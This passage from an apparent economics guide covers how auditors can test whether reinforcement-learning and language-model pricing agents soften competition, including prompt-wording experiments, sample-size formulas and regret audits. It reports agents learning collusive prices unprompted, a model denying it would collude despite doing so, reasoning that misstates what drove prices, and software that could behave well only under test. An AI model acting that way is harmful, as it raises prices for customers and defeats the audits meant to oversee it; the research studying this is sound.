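The two results for PPO differ widely, so the choice of method alone doesn't reliably predict prices. Prices also depend on the market. Deng and colleagues' PPO agents had a profit gain of 34% in a market with limited production capacity. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) found that both DQN and PPO agents consistently reached collusive prices in simulated markets modelled on airline tickets. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports average profit gains above 100% from agents that couldn't see their rivals' prices.

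Frick's main result is that the soft actor-critic agents raised their prices within 50,000 periods, compared with close to a million for Q-learning. If agents reprice every hour, 50,000 periods is still almost six years. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested, and where it was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

Frick treats the 36% as cases where the agents have learned to punish. This may be an overcount, because the share was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. At those prices, an agent is already charging nearly its best response, so it would gain almost nothing from a forced price cut whether or not its rival punished it. The PPO agents, by contrast, charged high prices whatever their rival did.

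A firm can also lose profit by keeping an agent that has stopped learning. Deng and colleagues had Q-learning agents with fixed strategies compete against new deep-learning agents. The Q-learning agents kept charging about 1.8, while the deep-learning agents learned to charge about 1.6. The deep-learning agents earned more than the joint-profit level, and the Q-learning agents earned roughly the competitive profit.

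### Separating the clause from the learning

Q-learning agents often reach a price of 50 without any softening clause, and even a difference between the two versions needs further checks.

After the basic test, the auditor can re-match the agents, pairing each with one from another run of the same version. If the clause also raises prices between agents that didn't train together, its effect doesn't depend on joint training. If the effect appears only in the original pairs, it may matter less for firms that train their agents separately, but it still matters when one vendor trains competing clients' agents together. The auditor should also let the re-matched agents continue learning for as long as the firm would plausibly leave them running, since high prices can return.

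**Varying the algorithm and its exploration.** The agents should include some that can evaluate every price and consider only current profit, which is easy in a simulation because the auditor knows the demand formula. In the two-agent market without a clause, these agents settle on a price of 40, which leaves plenty of room for an increase. Adding a reward for half the rival's profit should raise their price to 46. If patient Q-learning agents show a much larger increase, retaliation or the learning process accounts for the rest.

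Some tests should also give the two agents different settings. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, an agent that explored for longer than its rival earned more, because it could exploit the rival's strategy once that strategy had stopped changing.

The auditor should test the agents with the clause in both objectives, in only one and in neither. If only agent 1's reward includes half the rival's profit, the prices are 44.14 and 41.03, and the average markup index is 0.17, compared with 0.40 when both rewards include it. The 300-point penalty has no effect on the equilibrium when only one agent has it. That agent would match any price above 40, but its rival would still gain by undercutting, so both end up at 40. The auditor can also pair an agent with rivals that follow a simple script, such as charging a fixed price or punishing every price cut, to help show what the agent has learned to respond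 to.

**An auditor can add a clause that should do nothing.** Subtracting 300 points from the reward in every period leaves the ranking of prices unchanged, but it can still change how an agent learns, for example by making untried prices look better than those it has tried. If this dummy clause raises prices as much as the real one, the auditor has found an effect of the training process.

A clause can also appear harmless because prices are already high. If Q-learning agents reach a markup index of 0.67 both with and without the clause, prices may have had little room to rise further.

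### Experiments that changed the reward

Few published simulations have tested how changing the agents' objective affects competition, which is what an auditor most wants to know. Most reward every agent for its own firm's profit and vary the algorithm or the market. *Beyond Human Intervention*, whose own experiment is one of the exceptions, observes that economists have largely left the choice of reward function out of the discussion.

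In that experiment, a deep Q-learning agent entered a market against an incumbent with a fixed strategy. When its reward counted only its own results, the newcomer learned to exploit the incumbent. When the reward also gave weight to the incumbent's market share, the outcome was collusive. This agrees with the theory of shared rewards. However, only the newcomer was learning, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what happens when both firms adopt the clause.

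Calvano and colleagues' experiment with the weight on future profit, $\delta$, is the closest thing to a test of "Think long term". But changing $\delta$ also changes how fast an agent learns. When they reduced $\delta$ below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly instead of continuing to fall, and they suspected this side effect was the cause. In Q-learning, the influence of new information is roughly $\alpha(1-\delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. An auditor who lowers $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.35 would therefore have to lower $\alpha$ from 0.15 to about 0.012 to keep that influence the same, and should run the test with and without this adjustment.

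## Testing the wording on language-model agents

Prompts need their own test because a language model gets its objective as text, and a single phrase can change the prices it sets even if the stated goal, the payoffs and the market all stay the same. A Q-learning agent learns only from the numbers in its reward, so rewording the comments in its code does not change its prices.

Asking the model does not replace that test. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into colluding with competitors, and its answer was no. In their earlier experiments, agents built on GPT-4 had charged high prices without being told to.

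### Two prompts with the same goal

In those experiments, two agents competed for 300 periods in the logit market from the 2020 Q-learning study and could communicate only through their prices. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The long-run profit prompt also included the instruction "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt instead allowed risky or aggressive experiments, stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and told the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other strategy earned more.

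Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times with GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, and averaged the prices over the last 50 periods. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, a markup index of 0.48, which is equivalent to a price of about 47 in the two-agent market. The long-run profit prompt led to much higher prices. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such experiments.

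The experiment shows that wording matters, but the two prompts differ by more than one clause. The undercutting prompt has three phrases that the other lacks, and the other has a warning of its own. Permission to take risks might have lowered prices as much as the reminder about sales did. To find out which phrase is responsible, an auditor has to add each one separately to the text that both prompts share.

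The agents' efforts to avoid price wars may be one reason for the gap, but counting the sentences about price wars in their notes can't explain much. About 60% of the sentences about avoiding a price war came from agents with the long-run profit prompt, but sentences that mentioned price wars made up only 0.3% of all the agents' plans.

The experiment that planted such sentences in the agents' plans is better evidence. It used 3,024 trials from early periods of the runs, each with the agent's other notes erased. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, which is 0.09 on the markup index or about 1.30 in the two-agent market. It rose by 0.058 with the undercutting prompt but only 0.020 with the long-run profit prompt, presumably because agents with the long-run profit prompt were already avoiding price wars.

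The content of the planted sentences clearly mattered. Erasing the notes could have changed prices by itself, but prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers planted sentences about undercutting and erased the notes in the same way. These are effects on a single price straight after the change, so they don't show how much of the gap between the two prompts comes from worry about price wars.

True statements can have the same kind of effect on bidding. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Fish and colleagues reminded some pairs of agents that lower bids mean lower payments, and others that higher bids win more often. The first group kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, and the second kept 0.6%.

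An instruction can also fail to have its expected effect. Another version of the undercutting prompt set the goal as profit over many periods, with earlier profit always preferred to later profit. Impatient agents should find it harder to sustain high prices, but the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future made the model reason about it more. A simpler explanation for the unchanged price is that an agent that puts a weight of 0.99 on the next period's profit already prefers earlier profit, yet is patient enough to sustain a price of 55 in the two-agent market.

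### Do newer models respond to wording?

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these runs are mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the long-run profit prompt with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and set it to reason at length before answering. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, which gives markup indices of 0.70 and 0.55. This far more capable model still charged high prices. The researchers didn't repeat the undercutting prompt, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

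Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the long-run profit prompt, 76% of the 21 runs ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, only 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive level. The effect was in the same direction as with GPT-4, but prices were lower overall than with GPT-4, and only one of the 42 runs ended above the joint-profit price.

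| Model | Experiment | Markup index, long-run profit prompt | Markup index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Fish and colleagues | well above 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | Lu and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Garra | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fish and colleagues | 0.70 | not tested |

The DeepSeek figures in the table come from the one-third of runs that used the simplest currency unit, with seven runs for each prompt.

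Garra's replication gives better evidence that the wording changes prices than it does for the explanation of how. With GPT-4, agents given the long-run profit prompt also followed their rival's price changes more closely, which fits the idea that they punished price cuts harder. With DeepSeek-V3.1, however, agents given the undercutting prompt followed more closely. The agents' plans again differed by prompt, with 73.5% of the sentences about avoiding price wars coming from the long-run profit prompt. An auditor can rely on the finding that wording changes prices without knowing how it does so.

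Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared two similar wordings on a wider range of models, but each average came from only three runs, too few to settle much. In their three-firm market, adding the reminder that a lower price may increase sales cut the average profit gain of GPT-5 agents from 38% to 16% and raised that of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents from 2% to 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and results sometimes varied widely between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the plainer prompt, the standard deviation was 69 percentage points.

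The choice of model can matter at least as much as the wording. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) had agents compete against others built on the same model, with 20 runs for each of four models. It used Holm's correction, explained below, when comparing the models. Claude agents settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods, and 17 of their 20 runs ended near the monopoly price. Half of DeepSeek's runs were close to the competitive price, and the other half were well above it. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, because the agents happened to start there.

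In 14 of the 20 runs in that experiment, the GPT agents' prices drifted above the monopoly level. The agents drove away so many customers that their average profit was slightly below the competitive level, and the remaining customers paid more than a cartel would have charged. An auditor who looked only at profit might wrongly conclude that the agents competed hard.

### Prompts that another program rewrites

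A language model, rather than the firm, may write the wording. In Tian's experiment with a shared prompt, the two pricing agents ran on GPT-5.2 and began with no extra instructions. They competed in four simulated markets for 30 periods each, and then another language model studied the records and rewrote the prompt. This cycle ran three times. Tian allowed only general advice, without specific prices, and forbade using the prompt as a secret channel between the agents.

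The agents charged more than the competitive price even before the rewriting, but their prices were unstable. After the rewriting, their high prices were more stable and they shared the profit more evenly. They also behaved this way in four markets that were not used in the rewriting.

Much of the new text looks like ordinary business advice. The first revision told agents to think about their price relative to their rival's. The third told them to avoid ties, avoid being the most expensive, and stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results. It also recommended usually offering a clear but moderate discount. A steady discount on the rival's price is a beating rule in different words, and an auditor can assess it with the same four questions as any other clause.

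The evidence that rewriting made collusion *more* profitable is weak. Total profit didn't change significantly in any round. Each agent's profit was closer to its monopoly benchmark by the third round, with a p-value of 0.03. This means a difference at least this large would arise 3% of the time if the rewriting had no effect. The result would not be significant after correcting for the comparison of three rounds with the starting point.

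The result is also less surprising because the rewriting model's task was to increase aggregate profit using both agents' records, much as if a vendor had trained one model for two competing clients. To test what happens when a firm optimises only its own prompt, an auditor would have to score the revisions on that firm's profit while keeping the rival's prompt fixed. In both cases, the auditor should test the final text as well as the instructions that the firm originally approved.

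### The software around the model

The same prompt can lead to different prices depending on what other information the model receives and what actions it can take. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) call these conditions the deployment and vary them using Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. In their starting setup, which resembled Fish and colleagues' design, each agent set one price per period and received a full list of recent periods, including its rival's prices. This produced a markup index of about 1 in the logit market.

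Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index. Replacing the full list with a summary of how each price had performed also roughly halved it, and doing both lowered it further. Shortening the list made no such difference, so the form of the agent's memory mattered more than its length. Having the agent choose from a fixed grid of prices or give a probability for each price did not help either.

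In the version that differed most from the starting point, agents saw only summaries without the rival's prices, and every 50 periods they chose new probabilities for a fixed set of prices. The index was 0.13, which in the two-agent market would be a fall from about 55 to 42 with the same model and profit-oriented wording. This difference is slightly larger than the one between the two prompts with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1. The estimates of the separate effects are rough because each version had only five runs, and individual runs varied widely when the researchers changed what agents could see.

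Agents can also learn from their own sales, so hiding rivals' prices is not a dependable remedy. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that saw only summaries of its own results, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. The first agent kept returning to high prices. The second agent's summaries showed that it still sold at high prices, and it raised its prices too, staying just below its rival much of the time. Customers paid an average of 0.26 at the end of the run, compared with a competitive level of at most 0.126 and a maximum of 0.36.

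When the second agent could see its rival's price, customers paid almost the maximum. These were single runs, but the results are consistent with Keppo and colleagues' finding that unequal data lowers prices but doesn't necessarily make them competitive.

The model's settings can matter too. When two agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning off, they charged the maximum and split the profit equally. With moderate reasoning, one of them took 96% of the profit while prices stayed high. Bichler and colleagues also ran each of these pairings only once, so the results give a reason to record the reasoning setting but don't measure its effect.

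### A protocol for one clause

*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) reports a small test by two software engineers in which two Gemini agents, each acting for a firm, decided how much of two products to make. One prompt was worded in terms of dominating the market and using aggressive tactics, and the other in terms of efficiency and balancing supply and demand. Each firm specialised in one product by the second round with the efficiency wording, but the firms had only partly specialised by the fifth round with the dominance wording.

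The idea is worth testing, since firms are much more likely to write "optimise efficiency" than "collude". But each prompt ran for only ten rounds, and each round depended on the ones before it. The test therefore has roughly one observation per prompt and can't show how much two runs of the *same* prompt would differ. The prompts also differed in five places, including whether they named the competitor. Finally, the test measured how fast the firms specialised, which can save costs and doesn't necessarily mean that buyers pay more.

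Before testing the clause "Avoid price wars" in the prompt of a firm from the two-agent market, the auditor should check that the model can set prices at all. If the rival always charges 55, the agent should eventually find that 43.75 earns the most. An agent that can't do this may charge a high price by mistake. Fish and colleagues made a similar check with a single seller, and of the five models they tried, only GPT-4 found the best price. An earlier version of Garra's DeepSeek model failed it too.

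The auditor can write the clause several ways. They might use five versions, including "Avoid price wars", "Stay out of price wars" and "Price wars are bad for us, so keep clear of them", and ask someone else to confirm that all five mean the same thing. If a clause has two possible meanings, such as never *starting* a price war and never *fighting* one, each meaning needs its own set of versions. The dummy clause can be a sentence of similar length, such as "Report prices to two decimal places".

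Suppose the five versions change the markup index by 0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0 and −0.05. The average is 0.10, but nearly all of it comes from one wording, so the firm may be able to keep the policy and reword it. The auditor can't discover this by running one version more times.

**Testing both sides.** As with learning algorithms, the auditor runs the test with the clause in neither prompt, in one, and in both. Fish and colleagues gave the long-run profit prompt to one agent and the undercutting prompt to the other. Both agents charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the long-run profit prompt charged more than its rival and earned less, though it charged less than it did against an agent with the same prompt. A firm whose rival doesn't use such a clause might therefore drop its own voluntarily, if it noticed that it was earning less.

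The test should also include rivals that follow simple pricing rules. One of Bichler and colleagues' agents competed against a rule that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. By the third period, the agent was matching the rule's price exactly. Each tie split the customers, which the rule counted as a sale, so both prices climbed to the maximum by period 21. A clause that looks harmless between two language models might still soften competition when an agent faces the repricing tools that many small sellers use.

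**The test should use the same model and software as the firm.** The version, reasoning setting, memory, data feed and reply format should all match, since a change in any of them could alter the result. Old results for GPT-4 can suggest which phrases to try, but they can't establish that a prompt won't soften competition when it runs on a different model. The auditor should repeat the test when the vendor updates the model.

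Varying details that should make no difference is an easy check. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the model treated large numbers differently. The auditor can do the same by stating the two-agent market's prices in cents, which makes the competitive price 4,000. The auditor also needs to vary the starting prices, given the Gemini runs that stayed at their first price.

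The auditor should measure prices and count each run as one observation, using the average price over its last 50 periods, whether the run lasted 100 periods or 1,000. The auditor should also report how many runs ended above 40, to reveal splits like the one between DeepSeek's runs. Runs need to be long enough for late changes to appear. In one four-agent run by Bichler and colleagues, early attempts to raise prices failed, but all four agents charged the maximum from period 74 onwards.

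An agent's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for its prices. Lee and Park studied nine models in two-firm pricing and found no significant link between how accurately agents described what drove their pricing and how much they profited from high prices.

**Choose the number of runs from the spread.** A first batch of perhaps ten runs per version shows how much the results vary. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the markup index between runs and $d$ is the smallest effect worth finding, then the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

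$$n = 16\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. Halving the effect means four times as many runs. With a standard deviation of 0.45, the numbers are:

| Effect on the markup index | Effect on price in the two-agent market | Runs per version, one clause | Runs per version, twelve clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.50 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 20 | 35 |
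| 0.2 | 3 | 80 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 320 | 560 |

The formula slightly overstates what very small samples can detect. With three runs per version, an auditor could expect to detect only an effect of about 1 or more, which is the whole distance from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. Seven runs per version are enough to detect an effect as large as the one Garra found, but most single clauses will probably have a smaller effect than changing the entire prompt.

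These tests can be affordable. Garra's whole project, with 84 runs of 300 periods each, cost roughly 100 dollars. At that rate, 80 runs with a clause and 80 without would cost about 200 dollars, though using a leading model that reasons at length would cost considerably more.

**Correcting for testing many phrases.** If an auditor tests twelve harmless clauses at the 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one appears to raise or lower prices. To correct for this, the auditor uses Holm's method, which sorts the twelve p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The last column of the table shows how many runs it takes to meet the strictest threshold.

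The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every phrase the auditor tried, including rewordings that seemed uninteresting and were dropped. Testing clauses one at a time also misses combinations, such as a starting price of 50 that matters only alongside a penalty for undercutting. Twelve clauses make 66 possible pairs, so it makes sense to choose the few that theory suggests before testing begins.

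A clause that passes the threshold is worth testing again with a second batch of fresh runs. The largest measured effect out of twelve is probably partly due to chance, so the first batch will tend to exaggerate how much that clause changes prices.

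## Checking agents once they set real prices

A clause that passes a second batch of simulated runs may still raise prices when the customers and rivals are real. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue against relying on pre-launch tests because a live agent meets far more situations than a tester can simulate, and because a vendor could write software that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests.

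How much an auditor can learn after launch depends on whose records they have.

| Who is checking | Can see | Usually can't see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Its own objective, costs, sales and logs, and rivals' posted prices | Rivals' objectives, costs and sales | Its own clauses |
| A platform | Prices and sales of every seller on its site | Sellers' costs and objectives, and sales elsewhere | Settings in any repricing tool it offers |
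| An authority | Posted prices, and records it has the power to demand | Anything the firms didn't record | Very little while it investigates |

### How closely one price follows another

The auditor can start by measuring how far the agent's price moves when a rival's price moves. In the two-agent market, a profit-maximising agent with unit cost $c$ charges $25 + c/2 + p_j/4$, so it follows a quarter of any change in its rival's price. An agent with a matching rule follows all of it. With price records for many products, the auditor can estimate this slope, $b$, from the regression

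$$p_{i,t} = a + b\,p_{j,t-1} + g\,c_{i,t} + \text{product effects} + \text{date effects} + e_{i,t}.$$

Here $p_{j,t-1}$ is the last rival price the agent saw before it set its own. The product effects allow some products to be dearer all year, and the date effects allow all products to be dearer on the same day. Other clauses have slopes of their own:

| What the agent pursues | Slope | Its price when the rival charges 50 |
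|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 0.25 | 42.50 |
| Own profit, with a declared cost of 14.09 | 0.25 | 44.55 |
| Own profit plus half the rival's | 0.375 | 47.50 |
| Own profit plus all of the rival's | 0.50 | 52.50 |
| Match the rival | 1 | 50 |
| Own profit, minus 300 for undercutting a rival below 55 | 1, for rival prices from 40 to 55 | 50 |

The penalty produces the same slope as a matching rule, although the objective contains no reference to matching. An overstated cost changes the level of the price but not the slope, so the auditor needs the true cost to notice it.

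The benchmark slope of 1/4 is specific to this market. With demand $A - Bp_i + Cp_j$, the benchmark is $C/(2B)$. When products are identical, a competitive seller may stay one cent below its rival down to cost, which gives a slope of 1. The auditor therefore has to estimate how readily customers switch between sellers before interpreting the slope.

Shared shocks can also make competing agents look as if they are matching each other's prices. If both firms' unit costs rise by 3, both competitive prices rise by 2. When nothing else changes, the two prices always move together, and regressing one on the other without controlling for costs gives a slope of 1. A heatwave that raises demand for both firms' fans has the same effect, but is harder to correct for because firms have invoices for their costs and no equally clear record of demand.

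Even when shocks are independent, comparing prices from the same day can bias the auditor's estimate. Suppose each firm's cost varies separately and by similar amounts, and both agents have fully adjusted their prices. The regression then gives 0.47 instead of 0.25, because each agent's price depends on the other's. Economists correct for this with an instrument, which is something that moves the rival's price and affects the agent's price only through the rival's. If only firm 2's cost changes, rising by 15, its price rises by 8 and agent 1's by 2, which gives the correct ratio of 0.25.

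A firm checking its own agent can avoid most of this by running a copy of the agent on last month's inputs, changing only the rival's price, and seeing what the copy would have charged. It should test increases and cuts separately, since a pricing rule might respond to one but not the other, and repeat each input several times if the agent is a language model. An authority could ask the firm to run the same test.

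### What regret measures

Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by charging the best price available to it, given what its rival charged. Suppose both agents charge 50 for a week. Firm 1 earns 2,000 a day but would have earned 2,112.50 by charging 42.50, so its regret is 112.50 a day. If both charge 40, regret is zero. At a common price of $40 + x$, regret is $1.125x^2$ a day, which grows slowly at first, so an audit that allows regret of 18 a day, 1% of the competitive profit, would accept a common price of 44.

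Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit based on a stricter version called calibrated regret. They ask how much the agent would have gained by consistently replacing each price with another, for example by charging 43 whenever it charged 50:

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big].$$

Here $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in round $t$, and $\sigma$ is the rule for replacing prices. If $R$ approaches zero as the log gets longer, the agent is responding to its market as a competitor would.

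A small example shows why comparing the agent with one fixed price isn't enough. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer this way, while the best single price would have earned 0.177, so an audit of ordinary regret finds nothing wrong. But an audit of calibrated regret would detect that whenever seller 1 charged 0.66, it would have earned more by charging 0.60.

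### Running the audit on logged prices

The main obstacle is that a log contains sales only at the price the agent charged. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, think most real pricing agents also learn only from sales at the prices they charged. Hartline, Long and Zhang's solution is to have the agent choose its prices partly at random and log the probability of each price, the price drawn and the sales that followed.

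The auditor gives rare prices more weight. Suppose the agent charges 44 in 5% of rounds and sells 52 units each time. Each of those rounds counts as 52/0.05 = 1,040 units and every other round as zero, which averages to the correct 52. The auditor estimates regret from these figures, adds a margin of error, and passes the agent only if the total is at most twice the target. An agent that rarely experiments has a large margin of error and fails, so the burden of proof is on the seller. Almost any good algorithm can meet the requirement by occasionally picking a price at random, which reduces profit slightly.

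This version of the test needs too much data to be practical yet for a typical shop. With ten possible prices, each charged at least 1% of the time, and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 6.8 billion pricing decisions to reduce the margin of error to 5% of the highest possible revenue per decision. An agent that reprices every ten minutes makes about 53,000 decisions a year. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and a less cautious test might need far less data.

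*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement to try every price, because some sellers avoid certain prices for ordinary reasons, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For a price the agent never charged, the new test assumes the highest sales consistent with the log. If agent 1 has charged only 40 and 44 against a rival at 40, the test assumes it would have sold 60 units at 43, as many as it did at 40, and earned 1,980. It would actually have earned 1,782, less than the 1,800 it earned at 40, but the seller has to try 43 now and then to prove this.

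They also strengthen the case for calibrated regret. In a market they construct, one seller manipulates a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices. Both sellers still pass an audit of ordinary regret, even though neither has special knowledge of buyers. The two-agent market is safer because Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's inequality leaves 40 as the only outcome when neither agent has ordinary regret.

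The auditor also has to decide how long a round lasts. Suppose agent 2 matches every price within minutes and agent 1 has learned to charge 55. If each round in agent 1's log lasts a day, the recorded sales already reflect agent 2's reaction, so 55 looks like agent 1's best price and agent 1 passes. If each round ends before agent 2 reacts, the auditor can see from the log that agent 1 would have earned 253 more by charging 43.75, and agent 1 fails because of a clause in agent 2's objective. Short rounds are better at revealing the high price, but they don't show which agent's clause caused it.

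### Low regret at a high price

An agent can have no regret at all on its declared objective and still charge a high price, so the result of the audit depends on whether the auditor uses that objective or the firm's true profit:

| Clause in both objectives | Price | Regret on the declared objective | Regret on true profit | Unit cost that would make the price look competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
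| None | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Declared cost of 14.09 | 42.73 | 0 | 8 | 14.09 |
| Add half the rival's profit | 46 | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| 300-point penalty, starting at 50 | 50 | 0 | 113 | 25 |
| Add all of the rival's profit | 55 | 0 | 253 | 32.50 |

The regret audit must therefore use the firm's true profit. Even then, it would probably miss the overstated cost of 14.09, because a regret of 8 is less than half a percent of the firm's profit.

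The last column shows a related weakness in the original test. The auditor may not know the seller's cost, so the test accepts any cost within a plausible range. If that range extends to 25, two agents charging 50 pass with no regret. In a simulation by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, Q-learning agents that had the true cost settled on high prices. They failed the test when the auditor allowed only a narrow range of costs, but their regret looked low when the range extended far above the true cost.

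The 2024 paper accepts this gap on the grounds that a regulator can't know what a seller is thinking. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues recommended investigating which costs are reasonable, and mentioned that vendors could be required to log the cost each client enters. That log would help, but the declared cost may include overheads such as rent, so an auditor would still need the invoices.

Failing the audit doesn't prove that an objective contains a softening clause. An agent that learns badly, as Q-learning agents often do, also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues reply that better algorithms are easy to find, so a seller has little excuse for keeping a bad one. That may justify requiring the seller to replace the agent, but an auditor still wouldn't know from the result which line to change.

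### Switching a clause off in the real market

To find which clause in an agent's objective softens competition, the firm can switch off one clause for randomly chosen products or weeks and compare prices with and without it. The choice has to be random because managers might otherwise switch the clause off where prices were already falling.

The difficulty is that rivals react to the trial, and their reactions spill over into the products where the clause is still on. Suppose both firms' rewards include half the rival's profit, so every price is 46. Firm 1 removes its clause for a random half of its products, while firm 2 charges a single price across its whole range:

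| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| During the trial, products with the clause | 45.64 | 45.04 | 45.34 |
| During the trial, products without it | 41.26 | 45.04 | 43.15 |
| Firm 1 removes the clause everywhere | 41.03 | 44.14 | 42.59 |

The trial suggests that firm 1's clause raises the average price by 2.19, but the true increase is 3.41. The trial also shows no effect on firm 2's price, because firm 2 has lowered that price for both groups. Neither figure includes the effect of firm 2's own clause. If both firms dropped the clause, prices would fall by 6.

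Firms can reduce the spillover by randomising whole product categories or cities, as long as rivals price them separately. If firms instead switch the clause on and off by the week, a rival may not react until the following week, so they should use longer periods and ignore the first days of each. The number of observations is the number of categories, cities or periods, however many sales each contains.

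A platform that offers a repricing tool can measure a setting's effect on the whole market better than any single seller can, because it could disable the setting for every seller of some randomly chosen products. Auditors can also use accidents. For example, if an overloaded server skips some scheduled price changes for reasons unrelated to the products, an auditor can compare those products with the ones the server updated on time.

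### Petrol stations, Amazon sellers and job adverts

Economists studying real markets have mostly lacked such trials. They can see when a firm adopted pricing software, or occasionally which rule it chose, but seldom the software's objective.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for dates when a station's pricing abruptly began to look algorithmic. Most of these breaks came around the time the software spread. A station might adopt software because its local market is already changing, so they used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, since a decision for a whole brand is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

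Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted. Assad and co-authors' 2020 working paper put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both of two rivals adopted. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner and others quote these figures, but they are best treated as preliminary.

If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The result for pairs of stations resembles the effect of the 300-point penalty, which does nothing unless both agents have it. But agents that learned to retaliate, or that both matched prices, could produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the study which explanation is right without knowing the software's objective.

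Evidence from Amazon bears more directly on the clauses. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses data on sellers who let a repricing tool set their prices. After they switched it on, their own prices fell by 16.93% and market prices by 9.67%. According to Musolff's appendix, which follows about 27,000 offers, sellers' own prices fell by around 7% on the first day, but the lowest price on the market didn't move. By day 60, that lowest price was about 9% lower, so a one-week trial would have missed most of the drop.

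Prices were flat in the two weeks before activation, which makes it less likely that sellers turned to the tool when prices were already falling.

Some sellers instead used a "resetting" rule, which undercuts rivals but regularly returns to a high price to encourage them to follow. When a seller adopted this rule against fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. In Musolff's model, the rule works because an undercutting rival follows the price up as well as down. The average price is the monopoly price if one seller resets and the other only undercuts, but prices fall to cost if both use the same rule. An auditor who reads only one seller's rule therefore can't tell how it will affect prices.

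Resetting was still relatively rare in the data, but a platform or authority can detect it in posted prices. Musolff's detection program looks for at least seven price cuts in a row between two peaks, repeated at least four times. This definition is deliberately strict to avoid false alarms, so the program misses many real cycles.

The appendix also points to a possible problem for regret audits, which need cost data. Only 4,035 offers had data on both costs and sales, and their prices fell much less after activation, by an amount that was not statistically significant. Musolff suspects that sellers who report their costs are unusually sophisticated. An audit of volunteers could be similarly unrepresentative.

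*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers far more of the economy in much less detail. It counts a firm as using AI pricing if the firm advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing". Between 2010 and early 2024, such adverts grew more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs. Among listed American companies, each additional percentage point in a firm's share was associated with 0.259% more growth in its markup (sales divided by the cost of goods sold) from 2010 to 2023. The link was strongest for mid-sized firms, at 1.189%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for small and large ones.

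Adams and colleagues explain this correlation without any softening of competition, using a model in which a single monopolist uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. Job adverts are also a rough measure of adoption. Uber automated its surge pricing in 2012, but the measure detects nothing until 2013, and a firm that buys its software from a vendor may never advertise such a job. Job adverts also don't show which adopters compete with each other or what objectives their agents pursue, and researchers would need to know both to find out whether AI pricing softens competition.

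## Deciding whether a clause is justified and lawful

A clause that raises prices in every test may still be worth keeping, and it may well be legal. For example, a limit on how far an agent can cut its price in a day may soften competition a little, but it also stops a software error from selling the whole stock for almost nothing. Auditors can work through such cases by asking five questions in this order:

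1. How much does the clause raise prices?
2. How much of the market do the firms that use it cover?
3. Who pays?
4. What does the clause achieve?
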